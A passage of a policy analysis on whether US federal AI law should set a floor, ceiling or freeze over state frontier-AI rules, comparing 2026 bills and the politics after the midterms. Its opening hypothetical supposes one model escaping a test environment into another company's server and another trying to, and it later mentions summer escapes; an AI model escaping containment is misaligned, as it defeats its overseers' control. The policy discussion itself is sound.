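Suppose a state passes a reporting rule stricter than any now in force, requiring developers to tell the state within 24 hours if they lose control of a model or if a model tries and fails to escape a test environment. The federal rule gives them 72 hours and covers only actual loss of control. At 9 a.m. on a Monday, a developer learns that one of its models has escaped and entered another company's server, and that a firewall stopped a second model from escaping. Nobody is hurt, and neither model deceived anyone.

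| Federal law | The escape | The failed attempt | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-year freeze | Report to Commerce by 9 a.m. Thursday | No report | The state rule applies again after three years, unless Congress extends the freeze |
| Ceiling | Report to Commerce by 9 a.m. Thursday | No report | The state rule stays displaced until Congress changes the law |
| Floor | Report to the state by 9 a.m. Tuesday and to Commerce by 9 a.m. Thursday | Report to the state by 9 a.m. Tuesday | The state may tighten its rule further |

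Under a floor, the developer would probably send both governments the same report on Tuesday. The second report takes almost no extra work, and officials learn about the escape two days sooner. A freeze or a ceiling would lose more information about the failed attempt, because no government would hear of it. The FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general receive the federal reports, but they could not see information that the federal rule does not collect.

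A federal floor and a federal ceiling have nearly the same effect in a state with a weaker rule. California gives developers 15 days, so a federal 72-hour deadline would shorten their time under either approach.

A developer would do the same thing during a freeze as under a ceiling, but the state would keep its law on the books and could enforce it once the freeze ended. Three years is a long time in AI, though, and companies that had built their compliance around one federal rule would lobby to extend the freeze.

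### From a ceiling to a floor

The later proposals differ in both the federal duty they would impose and their treatment of the states. Only the Anthropic draft and the three most recent bills have known text, and the SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft.

| Proposal | Federal duty | Stricter state laws |
|---|---|---|
| Senate draft (Thune, Cruz, Klobuchar), September | Design products to prevent catastrophic risks; government could block unsafe models | Overridden |
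| Anthropic's draft, October | Outside evaluators, who would need no licence; government would have to persuade a court before blocking a model | Some overridden |
| Revised FRONTIER Act (Trahan), November | Independent verification; government could block dangerous models | Kept |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Approval needed before release of an advanced model | Kept |
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy) | Government safety standards and testing inside companies; government could block models | Kept |

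The Senate draft matters because John Thune, the Republican majority leader, is helping negotiate it. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report based on Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks. According to that report, the negotiators were still arguing about who would run the safety tests, and Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat involved, insisted that developers work with government experts.

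Politico published Anthropic's draft bill on October 16. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the bill would make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is today. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government acts first and the company sues, while under Anthropic's bill the government would have to prove an imminent catastrophic risk to a judge. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said the clause on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

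*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three most recent proposals. They rate the SAFE AI Act the strongest, partly because it would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require human oversight of AI research. The act would also make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. They rate Trahan's revision the least demanding, since it sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not signed on to the revision, though Trahan says the two are still talking.

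Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months. A ceiling that applied immediately would leave a gap during that time, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, while a floor would let the state laws apply in the meantime.

### Who wants what

The AI companies want a single set of rules, but they have disagreed about what obligations to accept in return. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to protect developers from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the government. That June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed the ten-year moratorium and asked for a federal transparency standard instead. But Anthropic's 2026 draft would also displace some state laws.

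The three frontier laws alone give developers little reason to want preemption, because one set of documents satisfies all three. They have more reason to worry about future laws, such as California's proposed shutdown orders and limits on AI research. The FRONTIER Act would also have made its own procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A predictable procedure had obvious appeal after the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, though a president could still have cited other grounds, such as export control.

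Trump wants to spare developers a patchwork of state laws that he thinks would slow them in competition with China. His administration has become less hostile to safety rules than it was in 2025. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, which is close to what Illinois will require from 2028.

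State officials of both parties have defended their authority. Forty attorneys general from both parties opposed the 2025 moratorium, and 17 Republican governors asked Congress to remove it. Thirty-six attorneys general objected again in November 2025. Republican officials had passed their own laws on child safety, deepfakes and artists' voices that a broad ban could have reached. On privacy, by contrast, the attorneys general who wrote to Congress were nearly all Democrats. A narrow ceiling that covered only catastrophic risk would give most Republican states little to defend.

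Safety and consumer groups agree on federal duties but not on how much state power to give up. In a September letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026), a coalition asked for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and a federal floor. The coalition included Public Knowledge, which had endorsed the FRONTIER Act two months earlier even though the bill set a federal ceiling. According to Capitol Releases, Public Knowledge had opposed the June draft because it would have blocked even light state transparency rules, and changed its position when the sponsors narrowed the preemption clause.

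Democrats in Congress were divided in the same way. Scott Peters of California said in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) that he preferred uniform standards to "a fifty-state patchwork". By November, Trahan, the bill's lead Democrat, had abandoned the federal ceiling on state rules.

### What the November elections change

Democrats won both chambers in the midterms. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) cites an Associated Press count of at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts changing hands. The pending AI bills will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027.

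Until now, Republican leaders decided which AI bills came to a vote, but they could not pass a moratorium. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. From January, Democratic leaders can keep any bill that preempts state laws from coming to a vote, so the chances of a moratorium like the one in 2025 are now close to zero.

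Democrats could block a federal ceiling on state AI laws much more easily than they could pass a federal floor. The morning after the election, Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thought they might end up with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 in the House. With 56 senators, they would still need four Republicans to end a filibuster. *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* (Revell, 2026) notes that Trump also keeps his veto. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, so on those figures Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and 29 House Republicans. A federal law needs a deal because either party can block the other's bill for the next two years.

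Trahan argued on December 1 that voters had backed AI rules and that Democrats should not wait until 2028 to write them (*Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*). Hashim, who also wants strong legislation, doubted that AI had decided many votes outside local races and ballot measures. If he is right, Republicans have little reason to think opposing a federal floor cost them seats.

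Two of the Democrats likely to negotiate a federal AI statute, Frank Pallone and Maria Cantwell, accepted preemption in earlier privacy bills. They are in line to chair the House and Senate commerce committees.

### Is this bargain easier than the privacy one?

The FRONTIER Act avoids the dispute over private lawsuits that helped defeat the privacy bills. It relies on officials, auditors and fines for enforcement and, like all the state frontier laws, doesn't let members of the public sue over a breach. The SAFE AI Act would reopen that dispute because it makes developers liable to the people their models harm.

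A federal AI statute would also take something away from fewer people than the 2022 privacy bill would have. That bill would have removed rights that Californians use themselves, but a uniform incident-reporting rule would not, and a strong federal version would give Californians more protection than they have. Federal officials can also do things that states cannot do well, such as testing models against classified information about weapons. The industry is smaller, and the leading developers already do much of what the bills require. Several have called for federal rules.

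Two things make the AI bargain harder. First, Democrats no longer need to give up state laws to get their bills written or voted on, although they may need to to get one signed. Second, the state requirements that are easiest to preempt are the ones companies mind least. A federal ceiling on disclosure, audits and incident reports would reduce developers' paperwork but leave California free to set safety standards and order shutdowns. Developers would want the ceiling to cover those powers too, and after this summer's escapes Democrats have less reason than ever to give them up.

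A federal AI statute still has better prospects than a federal privacy statute, because Republicans have withdrawn the concession that once won Democratic votes for privacy legislation. Republican leaders in the Senate have been negotiating over a duty of care for AI and a power to block models, both of which go further than any current state law. The remaining disagreement is mostly about who tests the models and how much the states must give up.
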